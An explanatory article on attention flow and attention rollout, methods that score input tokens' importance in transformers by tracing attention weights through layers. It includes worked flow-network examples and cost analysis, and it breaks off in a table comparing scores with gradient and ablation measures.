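# Attention flow: measuring token importance in transformers by maximum flow

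## What problem is attention flow meant to solve?

Attention flow is a method for estimating how much each input token contributes to what a transformer computes. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and a token is the unit of text it processes, either a word or a piece of a word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed the method in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, along with a simpler related method called attention rollout. Both start from the network's attention weights and address the same defect in them. A weight in an upper layer refers to a position in the layer below, where the vector no longer represents a single token. The name "attention flow" is also used for unrelated work, including the question-answering architecture in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) and a visualization tool by DeRose and colleagues,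 described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

### What a transformer layer does

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in and puts out one vector per position. In the design from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the kind of layer relevant here has an attention step, which moves information between positions, followed by a small feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately. Information can therefore move from one token's position to another's only through attention.

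For each position, the attention step computes three vectors from the current one: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j, which measures how well the two match, and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Softmax then turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one, called the attention weights wᵢⱼ. The output at i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. The weights depend on the input, so they differ from sentence to sentence.

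A layer does all this several times in parallel. Each parallel copy is called a head and has its own learned queries, keys and values, and therefore its own attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers, while the full vectors had 512. A layer of that model thus has eight attention weights between any two positions. Abnar and Zuidema average over the heads for most purposes, which gives one weight per pair.

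The other ingredient is the residual connection, through which the layer adds its input, unchanged, to the output of each of its two parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at a position as a running sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers have since added to it. In this account, a head reads from one token's running sum and writes to another's. The residual connection matters for attribution because it keeps a position connected to its own token even when all the attention weight is on other positions. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) still lists residual connections and the per-position networks as standard components, with changes mainly to the activation function and to where the layer normalizes its vectors.

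### Why the upper layers are hard to read

After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from every token that the position attended to. The second layer combines these already mixed vectors, and each later layer mixes them further.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much this happens in BERT, a 12-layer language model. They took the derivative of each internal vector with respect to each input token's vector and used its size to measure that token's influence. They then scaled the influences on each internal vector to sum to one. A position's own token had a median share of the influence of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the most influence at 30% of positions.

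In the same work, Brunner and colleagues also found that an upper-layer position still carries a recognizable trace of the token it started from. They trained a linear map to recover the original token from the vector at its position, choosing the nearest candidate from the same sentence, and on the last layer it was right for 93% of tokens. But the vector also carries a great deal of other information, which is a problem for attribution because a weight on the position of "key" passes on whatever the vector there has gathered.

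Pictures of attention usually draw a line from one word to another, although the weight connects two vectors that each mix information from several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema distinguish "embedding attention", the raw weights between the vectors of neighbouring layers, from "token attention", the attention that a position gives to the input tokens themselves. Their two methods convert embedding attention into token attention. They present the result as a diagnostic tool for a finished model and do not claim that it improves the model.

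Abnar and Zuidema's test case shows why one would want the conversion. They trained a transformer with six layers and eight heads to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and disregard "cabinets". The classifier uses the final vector of an extra input position, so the obvious way to find out which words mattered is to look at the attention weights from that position in the last layer. The model chose correctly 96% of the time, but in the example sentences they plotted, the raw weights showed a distinct pattern only in the first couple of layers and were almost uniform above layer three. Their explanation is that the upper vectors have absorbed so much context that they may all carry similar information, in which case it hardly matters where the weight goes.

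Attention in the top layer can be uniform even when the output depends much more on some input words than on others. Suppose the classifying position gives 0.2 of its attention to each of the five words in "the key to the cabinets", and each of those five positions gives 0.6 of its attention to "key" in the layer below. Ignoring residual connections, "key" then accounts for 5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.6 of what reaches the top, three times its weight in the top layer.

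It is less clear how general the flattening is. Abnar and Zuidema infer it from a few plots of one small model. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) treats growing diffuseness with depth as a general limitation of raw attention. But Brunner and colleagues cite work by Clark and colleagues on BERT in which attention in the deep layers concentrates on full stops and commas, which is far from uniform but no more helpful. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that in DeiT-Tiny, an image model, attention shifts towards the background in the final layers. In all these cases the weights of a single high layer seem to be a poor guide to token importance, and flatness is only one of the reasons.

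### Following the weights down: attention rollout

If a weight in the last layer applies to a mixture, it is natural to trace that mixture back through the layers to the input. Abnar and Zuidema represent this as an attention graph, whose nodes are the token positions at each layer, with the input tokens at the bottom. An edge connects each position to every position in the layer below and is weighted by the attention between them. Each path from a top position to an input token is one route by which the token could have influenced that position.

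The residual connections need a place in the graph too. If W is the matrix of a layer's attention weights and V the stack of vectors that enter the layer, then on a simplified view the layer puts out V + WV, which is (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The rows of W + I sum to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it:

Aᵢ = ½Wᵢ + ½I for layer i.

Each position therefore keeps half its weight and distributes the other half in proportion to its attention. This even split is a convention, and it doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the vector carried over and the vector that attention adds.

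Attention rollout reads each weight in this graph as a proportion, the fraction of a node's content that came along that edge. Under this reading, the amount that travels along a path is the product of the weights on its edges, and a token's total contribution is the sum of these products over all paths that lead to it. There are many such paths. With ten tokens and six layers, 100,000 of them join any top position to any input token. Nobody has to list them, because matrix multiplication does the sum:

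R₁ = A₁, and Rᵢ = AᵢRᵢ₋₁ for every later layer.

The entry of Rᵢ in row p and column q is the rollout score of input token q for position p at layer i. Elhage and colleagues use much the same algebra to expand a product of layers into a sum over end-to-end paths, but they also include the matrices that transform the vectors along the way, while rollout keeps only the attention weights.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, point out that since each row of Aᵢ sums to one, each row of the product does too. Rollout scores therefore divide a fixed total among the input tokens, and one token's score can rise only if another's falls. Biccari and colleagues also describe how rollout can lose detail. Multiplying such matrices can make the rows of the product more and more alike, until every output position has nearly the same scores regardless of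 what it was attending to. In transformers they trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, this convergence grew stronger with depth. Some tokens can still stand out, because the shared scores need not be uniform, but the differences between output positions fade.

### Weights as limits

Attention flow keeps the attention graph, including its residual connections, but gives the weights a different meaning. It treats the graph as a flow network, a concept from graph theory that is easiest to understand by picturing water moving through pipes.

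Suppose a reservoir supplies a town through two pumping stations, one north and one south. The pipe from the reservoir to the north station can carry 6 litres a second, and the pipe from there to the town can carry 9. On the southern route, the first pipe can carry 4 litres a second and the second can carry 3. Each route can deliver only as much as its smaller pipe can carry, which is 6 litres a second for the northern route and 3 for the southern, so the town can get at most 9 litres a second.

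The reservoir is called the source and the town the sink. An edge's capacity is the most it can carry. A flow assigns an amount to every edge so that no edge carries more than its capacity and, at every node other than the source and the sink, as much leaves as arrives (conservation). The value of a flow is the total that reaches the sink, and a maximum flow is one with the greatest possible value. A cut is a set of edges whose removal separates the source from the sink, and a minimum cut is one with the least total capacity. Here, the minimum cut consists of the pipes with capacities 6 and 3, so its capacity is 9, the same as the value of the maximum flow. By a classical theorem, the two are always equal, so the tightest bottleneck determines how much can flow from source to sink.

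Attention flow treats attention weights as capacities. Abnar and Zuidema score an input token by the maximum flow between a source, which is the position of interest in an upper layer, and a sink, which is the token itself. With its numbers divided by ten, the same small network can represent a model with two layers and two tokens, "key" and "cabinets", whose weights already include the residual connections. The top position gives 0.6 to the middle position of "key" and 0.4 to that of "cabinets". The middle position of "key" gives 0.9 to the token "key" and 0.1 to "cabinets", and the middle position of "cabinets" gives 0.3 to "key" and 0.7 to "cabinets".

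| Input token | Rollout: multiply along each path, then add | Flow: the narrowest edge limits each path |
|---|---|---|
| "key" | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| "cabinets" | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |

In a graph this small, one can find the maximum flow by adding up the smallest edge capacity on each path. With more layers, paths share edges, and this sum would put more flow through a shared edge than it can hold, so the method needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

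Both methods rank "key" first here. The flow scores sum to 1.4 because each token's score is computed separately, with the network's full capacity available to it. Each score is an upper limit on how much could have come from that token, not a share of a total. The gap between the two tokens is also relatively smaller under flow. Abnar and Zuidema observed something similar in their model, where rollout concentrated on a few tokens and flow spread its scores over the whole set of heavily attended ones.

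Rollout treats attention weights as proportions, which is closer to what a layer literally does than flow's treatment of them as capacities. The output of attention is a weighted sum whose weights are proportions, while "capacity" is a metaphor. But those proportions apply to value vectors. Treating them as proportions of a token's influence means ignoring the contents of the value vectors, the normalization and the feed-forward networks, all of which Biccari and colleagues list among the things rollout leaves out. Abnar and Zuidema defend flow by arguing that, because the graph already contains so many simplifications, rollout's strictness does not make it more accurate, and a looser reading may do better. In their main test, flow's scores agreed somewhat more closely than rollout's with other measures of importance. The case for capacities has to rest on evidence of that sort, since the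 architecture gives no reason to prefer them.

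## How is attention flow computed?

Attention flow starts from the attention weights that a trained transformer produces for one input. A model with L layers and h heads per layer produces L × h × n² weights for an input of n tokens, so the six-layer, eight-head model that Abnar and Zuidema trained produces 4,800 for a ten-token sentence. The method turns these weights into a flow network and runs a standard maximum-flow algorithm on it. Most of the choices that affect the scores are made before the algorithm runs, and papers that use the name "attention flow" differ in some of them.

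### From weights to capacities

Abnar and Zuidema first average the heads in each layer into one matrix, which reduces the 4,800 weights to 600 and keeps the sum of each row at one. Averaging also gives a connection low capacity if only one head focuses on it. If one head out of eight gives all its attention to "key" and the other seven give it none, the averaged weight is 0.125, the same as if all eight heads gave it 0.125 each. The flow network therefore loses the difference between one specialized head and eight unfocused ones.

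The second step adds the residual connection. As in rollout, the averaged matrix W becomes A = ½W + ½I, but here the entries of A are edge capacities. Every edge from a position to itself in the layer below has a capacity of at least 0.5, and every edge between different positions has a capacity of at most 0.5. The path straight down from a position to its own token can therefore carry at least 0.5, so a position's flow score for its own token never falls below 0.5, however deep the model is. Rollout multiplies the weights along this path, so in a 12-layer model the path may contribute as little as 0.5¹², or about 0.0002. Flow therefore depends more heavily than rollout on the even split between attention and the residual connection.

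Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) treat this step as optional in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) skip it in the variant they label attention flow in *Generalized Attention Flow*, using only the averaged weights.

Averaging over heads hides what each one does, so Abnar and Zuidema describe in an appendix how to score a single head. To score head k in layer i, they use only that head's weights in layer i and merge the heads in every layer below. They merge the lower heads because each layer combines its heads' outputs before passing them on, so a head in layer 4 works on vectors that every head in layer 3 contributed to. For rollout, the result is the head's matrix multiplied by the ordinary rollout of the layers below.

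The main text averages the lower heads, but the appendix sums them. This matters little for rollout because, leaving the residual connection aside, summing eight heads multiplies every score by the same factor. The choice has more effect on flow. Summing makes the lower pipes eight times as wide but leaves the pipes in layer i unchanged, so the bottleneck moves towards the top. Averaging avoids this by keeping all the layers on one scale.

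Metzger and colleagues also try building the whole network from a single head number, such as head 3 in every layer. They warn that heads with the same number can have independent tasks in consecutive layers, but report that the tasks tend to stay the same and that the results were easy to interpret. However, the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with their output weights, would not affect what the model computes, but it would change these single-head scores, unlike scores computed by merging the lower heads.

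### Laying out the network

The original paper explains the network in words, and Metzger and colleagues later wrote it out formally. The network has L + 1 columns of n nodes each, one column for the input tokens and one for the output of each layer. In an encoder, where every position can attend to every other, n² edges join each column to the next. The edge between position p in a layer's output and position q in the column before it has a capacity equal to the entry in row p and column q of that layer's matrix A. With ten tokens and six layers, the network has 70 nodes and 600 edges.

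The next step is to choose a source and a sink. In the original paper, the source is the upper position of interest and the sink is an input token. Abnar (2020), in *attention flow*, a blog post explaining the method, instead describes the flow as running from the token up to the position, as do Metzger and colleagues. The maximum flow is the same in either direction, because reversing every edge turns any valid flow into another valid flow of the same value.

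The score depends on which upper position is chosen. In a classification model, the natural choice is the extra position whose final vector goes to the classifier. When no position stands out, Metzger and colleagues connect all the final positions to one terminal node through edges of unlimited capacity, and the score then measures how much flow can get from a token to anywhere in the last layer. The upper position can also be in a lower layer. A position in the first layer has only one edge to each token, so the flow score is that edge's capacity and equals the rollout score.

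### Running the solver

The remaining problem is a textbook one, and Abnar and Zuidema leave the choice of algorithm open. The oldest method, from Ford and Fulkerson (1956), starts with no flow. It finds a path from source to sink on which every edge has spare capacity, sends as much flow along it as the edge with the least spare capacity allows, and repeats. It can also redirect flow that it sent along an edge earlier, so a poor early choice of path doesn't stop it from reaching the maximum. When no further path exists, the flow is a maximum.

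A solver usually returns more than the value of the maximum flow. The Python interface to JGraphT, a library of graph algorithms, for example, also returns the flow on each edge and a cut. Attention flow in its original form needs only the value, which is the token's score. One then moves the sink to the next token and runs the solver again.

### A worked example

This example uses a model with two input tokens and three layers, where the position of interest, T, is in the third layer. The two positions after layer 1 are a₁ and a₂, and the two after layer 2 are b₁ and b₂. The capacities below include the residual connections.

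| From | To position 1 in the layer below | To position 2 in the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| T (layer 3) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b₁ (layer 2) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b₂ (layer 2) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| a₁ (layer 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| a₂ (layer 1) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products. The share of input 1 in b₁ is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, and its share in b₂ is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. T weights b₁ and b₂ equally, so input 1 scores the average of these shares, 0.64, and input 2 scores the remaining 0.36.

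For flow, four paths lead from T to input 1, and each can carry as much as its narrowest edge.

| Path to input 1 | Capacities | Smallest |
|---|---|---|
| T, b₁, a₁ | 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| T, b₁, a₂ | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1 |
| T, b₂, a₁ | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3 |
| T, b₂, a₂ | 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.4 |

These add up to 1.3, which is more than the network can carry. The first two paths share the edge from T to b₁ and would send 0.6 through it, but its capacity is 0.5. The other two would send 0.7 through the edge from T to b₂, which also has a capacity of 0.5.

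A solver tracks the remaining capacity of each edge. It might send 0.5 along the first path, which fills the edge from T to b₁. It can then send 0.3 through b₂ and a₁, which fills the edge from a₁ to input 1, and finally 0.2 through b₂ and a₂, which uses the remaining capacity from T to b₂. The total flow is 1.0. It can't be higher, because the two edges leaving T form a cut with a capacity of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

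Input 2 shows why a solver must be able to redirect flow. Suppose it first sends 0.2 through b₂ and a₁, then 0.3 through b₂ and a₂, and then 0.1 through b₁ and a₂. The total is 0.6, and no path has room left. T could still send 0.4 to b₁, but the edges from b₁ to a₂ and from a₁ to input 2 are full. The solver therefore moves the first 0.2 from a₁ to a₂, where there is still room, so that b₁ can send 0.2 through a₁. This brings the total to 0.8. The minimum cut here is the two edges into input 2, with capacities of 0.2 and 0.6.

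The flow scores are therefore 1.0 and 0.8, compared with 0.64 and 0.36 for rollout. Dividing the flow scores by their sum gives shares of 0.56 and 0.44, which are still much closer together than rollout's. The cuts also show which capacities limit the flow; extra capacity in layer 2 would change neither score. *FlowPrune* (2025) uses the same theorem about cuts to help decide which edges and layers can be removed from the graph before running the solver.

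### One run per token, or one run for all

The example follows the original procedure, per-token flow, which computes the maximum flow to each input separately, with the network's full capacity available each time. The capacity of 0.5 from T to b₁ therefore counted in full towards both input 1 and input 2.

The alternative, single-run flow, computes one maximum flow for all the tokens together and scores each token by the total flow out of its node. Capacity used for one token is therefore no longer available to another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, interpret the method this way when they connect it to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group.

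The two procedures give different scores. Suppose both inputs in the example drain into a shared sink, with T still as the source. The maximum flow is 1.0, the most that T can send, so the two scores must add up to 1.0. One maximum flow sends everything to input 1, another sends 0.2 to input 1 and 0.8 to input 2, and any split in between is also possible. A token's score can therefore depend on which maximum flow the solver returns.

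| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Per-token flow | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Single-run flow from T | between 0.2 and 1.0 | between 0 and 0.8 | 1.0 |

The per-token scores are the upper ends of the single-run ranges. For any given network and source, a token's per-token score is the most that any single-run maximum flow could give it. Rollout's division, 0.64 and 0.36, also lies within the ranges, because rollout is one of the maximum flows from T. In rollout, T sends out one unit and every node passes on what it receives in proportion to its weights, so no edge carries more than its capacity. A token's per-token flow score is therefore never lower than its rollout score.

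Azarkhalili and Libbrecht build a larger network that needs only one run. They add a "super-source" joined to every position in the last layer and a "super-target" joined to every input token, for a total of n(L + 1) + 2 nodes. The added edges have a capacity of n, which is large enough that they never restrict the flow when the other capacities are attention weights. Their procedure also makes an integer version of the capacities by multiplying them by a power of ten large enough to bring the smallest positive weight to at least one, then dropping the fractions.

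When every final position is a source, the first layer largely determines the scores. The edges of that layer have a total capacity of n, since each of its n rows sums to one, and a token can receive no more than the sum of its own column. If the total flow is close to n, nearly every edge in the first layer must be full, and each token's score must be close to the total attention it receives there. In the example, removing T and treating b₁ and b₂ as the outputs gives a maximum flow of 1.8 out of a possible 2. Input 1 then gets between 1.0 and 1.2, and input 2 between 0.6 and 0.8. The upper limits are the total attention each input receives in the first layer.

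This may help explain a result that Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report. For the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", their attention-flow variant scored the words almost uniformly and failed to identify "smart" as important. Unlike the original method, the variant leaves out the residual connection, starts from all the final positions, and computes one flow for all tokens, so its performance is weak evidence about per-token flow.

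### Why the scores bunch together

Every cut puts a limit on the flow, whether or not it is the minimum cut, so two cuts that are easy to find give bounds that hold for any input. The first consists of all the edges that leave the upper position. Their capacities are that position's row of A, which sums to one, so no per-token score can exceed 1. (With all the final positions joined to one terminal, this bound rises to n.) The second cut consists of all the edges that arrive at the token, whose capacities add up to the total attention the token receives in the first layer, residual connection included. For token q and a single upper position, the two bounds together are:

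score of q ≤ min(1, Σₚ A₁[p, q]).

In the worked example, the inputs receive 1.2 and 0.8 in the first layer, so their ceilings are 1.0 and 0.8, and both scores reach them. The smaller network with "key" and "cabinets" has the same ceilings, but its scores are only 0.9 and 0.5 because a cut through the middle of the graph has less capacity.

These ceilings all lie between 0.5 and 1, however unevenly the model distributes its attention, because the residual connection alone gives every token 0.5 in the first layer. Attention beyond a total of 1 doesn't raise a token's ceiling, so a token that receives 3 in the first layer has the same ceiling as one that receives 1.

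Adding layers tends to push flow scores towards their upper limits, because each layer adds routes. Suppose a model reads ten tokens and every position spreads its attention evenly. Each edge between two different positions then has a capacity of 0.05. The maximum flow from one position to another position's token is 0.05 with one layer, 0.5 with two and 0.95 with three. Rollout gives the same token 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875. After three layers, the ten flow scores sum to 9.55, while the rollout scores still sum to 1.

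This helps explain why flow spread its weight more widely than rollout in Abnar and Zuidema's plots. They concluded that flow can identify a group of important tokens without sharply distinguishing between them. In one example, the model had to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural in a sentence about an article on large systems. Flow gave relatively high scores to both "article", the subject, and "systems", the distracting plural, and rollout also scored both words highly.

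Rollout is sharper than flow partly because its scores share a fixed total and partly, as Abnar points out, because it multiplies the weights along each path. If one path has six edges of weight 0.9 and another has six of weight 0.6, the products are 0.53 and 0.05, a ratio of more than eleven to one. Flow along a path is limited by the smallest capacity, so the same paths carry 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. Flow can also erase real differences, because two tokens that both reach 1.0 are tied even if one received three times as much attention as the other in the first layer.

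## What does it cost next to rollout?

Attention flow takes far more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give bounds of O(d n²) for rollout and O(d² n⁴) for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. The O means the number of steps grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplies the rollout bound by four and the flow bound by sixteen.

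### Where the bounds come from

The attention graph has n² edges between consecutive layers, or d n² in all. The rollout bound equals this number, and the flow bound is its square. With 12 layers, as in BERT, and 512 tokens, the graph has 12 × 512² = 3,145,728 edges. The bounds are therefore about 3.1 million steps for rollout and 9.9 trillion for flow, a factor of 3.1 million.

The rollout bound holds only for the scores of a single output position. One can compute these by multiplying that position's row of the top matrix by each lower matrix in turn, down to the input. Each step multiplies a row of n numbers by an n × n matrix, which takes n² multiplications. The recursive formula for rollout instead multiplies whole matrices, which gives scores for every output position. Multiplying two such matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, so the total is about d n³, or 1.6 billion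 in this example. That is 512 times the published bound for rollout, but only about 1/6,000 of the bound for flow.

Abnar and Zuidema state the flow bound without deriving it, and the best-known textbook algorithms have higher bounds. The Edmonds–Karp algorithm, a version of Ford and Fulkerson's method that always picks a path with the fewest edges, takes at most on the order of V E² steps on a graph with V nodes and E edges. Dinic's algorithm handles all the shortest paths together before moving on to longer ones, which lowers the bound to V² E. Since the attention graph has roughly d n nodes, these bounds become d³ n⁵ and d³ n⁴. Other algorithms have a bound of V E, or about d² n³ steps for one run. Running one of them once for each token would take about d² n⁴ steps, which matches the published bound, so that bound may cover all the tokens and not just one.

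Newer algorithms have much lower bounds, and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tabulate four of them. They credit the lowest bound to Chen and colleagues (2023), whose algorithm runs in "almost-linear" time, meaning the number of steps grows only slightly faster than the number of edges. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's own experiments used an older algorithm by Lee and Sidford (2014), with a bound of E√V times some logarithmic factors.

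| Algorithm | Bound for one run | On the attention graph | 12 layers, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmonds–Karp | V E² | d³ n⁵ | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Dinic | V² E | d³ n⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Lee and Sidford, without logarithms | E √V | d¹·⁵ n²·⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁸ |
| Chen and colleagues, without logarithms | slightly above E | slightly above d n² | above 3.1 × 10⁶ |

The table is a better guide to how running time grows than to how long a run will take. The textbook bounds describe the worst case, and solvers usually finish far sooner. The table makes the newer bounds look better than they are because it omits factors that can be large. The newer algorithms assume whole-number capacities and slow down as the capacities grow. If the largest capacity is a million, the squared logarithm in Lee and Sidford's bound alone is about 400.

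A newer algorithm isn't necessarily better for this graph. One of the other 2023 bounds grows as E to the power 1.48. Because the attention graph has so many edges per node, that is about 17 times Lee and Sidford's figure in this example, ignoring logarithmic factors. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also warn that even the almost-linear algorithms can require a lot of computation on long inputs.

### Many runs, and little help from a GPU

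The figures in the table are for one run of the solver. Per-token flow needs a separate run for each input token, so a 512-token input takes 512 runs to score the tokens for one output position. Scoring them for every output position, as rollout's full matrix product does, takes 512² = 262,144 runs. Even with an almost-linear solver, per-token flow for one output position would take at least on the order of d n³ steps, as many as rollout takes for all positions. Single-run flow avoids the separate run for each input token, though its scores are not always unique.

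Rollout also makes better use of the hardware. A GPU is fast when it can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, as it can in a matrix product, where each entry can be computed independently. A solver that works path by path can't do this, because the capacity left for the next path depends on what the earlier ones used. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht list this as a limitation of their method and say that optimization problems generally can't be solved in parallel. That is too pessimistic for per-token flow, because the run for one token doesn't depend on the run for any other. A machine with 64 processor cores could work on 64 tokens at a time, though the total amount of work would stay the same.

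Both methods need the full attention matrices, which much current software avoids storing. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention on GPUs, works through each matrix in blocks and never stores the whole matrix. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) describes a way to sharpen attention inside language models, and this method can't use FlashAttention for the same reason. The sharpening adds almost nothing to the memory that ordinary attention code needs. The rest of the extra memory it uses compared with FlashAttention goes to storing the full matrices.

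For an input of 8,192 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads produces 68.7 billion attention weights, which take up 137 gigabytes at two bytes each. About half of them are zero if each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Averaging the heads as each layer finishes reduces the total to 4.3 gigabytes. Rollout can use even less memory by multiplying each layer's matrix into a running product and then discarding the matrix. A flow solver has to keep every layer's matrix because it may need to redirect flow anywhere in the graph.

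### Measured times

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht timed their methods and eleven others on their example sentence about the smart dog. Rollout took 0.154 seconds and attention flow took 2.301, about 15 times as long. Two well-known methods that don't rely on attention weights took slightly longer than flow. KernelShap, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on many partly masked copies of the input, took 2.342 seconds. Integrated gradients, which averages the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, took 2.701 seconds. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht conclude that their flow methods have running times comparable to those of other attribution methods.

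This conclusion is safe only for short inputs. BERT would split the sentence into 14 tokens, including the two markers it adds, which gives a graph of 12 × 14² = 2,352 edges. At 512 tokens, the graph has over 1,300 times as many. KernelShap and integrated gradients also slow down on longer inputs, but their running time is roughly the time for one run of the model multiplied by a number of runs that the user chooses. The time for flow depends on the size of the graph, so the ranking of the methods by speed could easily change on longer inputs.

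The measured variant also computes one flow for all the tokens, so per-token flow would probably have taken longer. But some of the 2.301 seconds may have been spent on work unrelated to flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's two other variants, which take their capacities from gradients, took almost the same time, at 2.305 and 2.306 seconds. Yet a method in the same comparison that does little more than compute gradients took 1.554 seconds. Their code may compute gradients for all three variants, including the one that doesn't use them, in which case the solver takes well under a second. But the gradient method came from a different code base, so we can't confirm this from the comparison.

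Metzger and colleagues also timed per-token flow on GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, as it continued the prompt "My name is John, my profession is". The computation took 1.38 seconds after the first predicted token, 1.50 after the fourth and 2.09 after the sixth. They ran it on a personal machine with NetworkX, a graph library written mainly in Python, so a compiled solver would probably be faster. The time rose by about half as the text grew by five tokens, but three timings on one prompt are too few to estimate a trend.

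No one seems to have published a running time for attention flow on a long input. The nearest recent figure is for a different attribution method, which uses second derivatives of the model's output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports 1,230 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens, or about 1.2 seconds each, and describes this as computationally demanding. Splitting each input into overlapping windows reduced the total to 690 seconds, with a modest loss of accuracy. For one 2,048-token input, attention flow in a 12-layer model would need a graph with 50 million edges and, in its per-token form, 2,048 runs of the solver.

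### Comparisons that left flow out

There is less evidence about attention flow because it takes so much computation. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf tested a rival method against rollout on images and text, but left out attention flow "for computational reasons". Their 2021 paper, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, calls flow too slow for large-scale evaluations and again uses rollout as a baseline.

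Neither paper gives a running time for flow, but the size of the first paper's tests makes the decision easy to understand. One test used the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of 50,000 labelled photographs. A common type of image model cuts each photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and adds a position for the classifier, making 197 tokens. Per-token flow would need 197 runs for each image, or nearly ten million for the whole set.

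Large tests are more practical with single-run flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht evaluated their variant on 5,000 texts from each of several collections, including film reviews much longer than the sentence they timed. At 2.3 seconds per text, 5,000 texts would take a little over three hours, and longer texts would take more. They compared their methods with rollout but not with the original per-token flow, so these later benchmarks provide a good deal of evidence about rollout's accuracy but very little about per-token flow's.

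### Shrinking the network

Some of the computation is easy to avoid. Metzger and colleagues point out that one has to build the network only once, since the layers stay the same from token to token. One can also remove edges that can't carry any flow. If the source is one position in the top layer, these include the edges that leave the other top positions and the edges into every input token except the current sink. Removing both sets leaves (d − 2)n² + 2n edges, about a sixth fewer for 12 layers and 512 tokens, and doesn't change any score.

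Metzger and colleagues suggest approximations that save more computation. The first is to skip some of the inner layers, or to merge several layers into one by averaging their attention weights. This again relies on heads keeping the same tasks from layer to layer. The second is to group tokens, for example by treating "predict" and "ed" as a single node. Merging layers in pairs halves the number of edges. Grouping tokens in pairs leaves a quarter of the edges and also halves the number of runs.

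These approximations can change the scores considerably, because flow depends on how many routes the layers provide. In the earlier example of ten tokens with evenly spread attention, three layers gave a position's own token a score of 1.0 and every other token 0.95. All three layers have the same weights, so averaging them into one changes no capacity, but the scores fall to 0.55 and 0.05, an elevenfold difference. The wider gap may be useful, since flow scores bunch closely together in deep networks. But averaging layers makes the number of layers in the network a setting that the user chooses, and scores from networks of different depths are not comparable.

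Another way to save time is to replace the maximum-flow calculation with something simpler. FlowTracer, a method from *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), does this. It picks out the tokens that deserve the most credit when a language model learns from its own answers. It averages the attention over heads and over the middle third of the layers, which leaves a graph with one node per token. Working back from the answer, it calculates how much of each token's influence reaches the answer, and it rescales the edges so that the flow out of each token sums to one. It then sends one unit of flow forward from the question.

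FlowTracer increased training time by 2.2% to 4.5%. Dong and colleagues call the edge weights "capacities", but the weights determine how each token divides its flow and are not upper limits. The calculation is therefore closer to rollout than to attention flow, and it needs no maximum-flow solver.

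## Do its scores agree with gradients and ablation?

The extra computation is worthwhile only if attention flow identifies the tokens that a prediction depends on. Nobody knows the true importance of each token, so Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with estimates from gradients and ablation, neither of which uses attention weights as scores. Flow agreed with both much better than the last layer's raw weights did. But the first layer's raw weights did almost as well as flow, and in a later masking test, flow did no better than last-layer attention.

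### The 2020 experiment

The comparison used two measures on the six-layer model described earlier, which predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. Blank-out, an ablation test, replaces one token at a time with an unknown-word symbol and records how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changes. The input gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a token's vector.

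Abnar and Zuidema scored each token in 2,000 test sentences by the attention it receives from the classifying position, using raw weights, rollout and flow. They compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the tokens in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the average correlations for each layer they took scores from.

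| Layer | Blank-out: raw | Blank-out: rollout | Blank-out: flow | Gradients: raw | Gradients: rollout | Gradients: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
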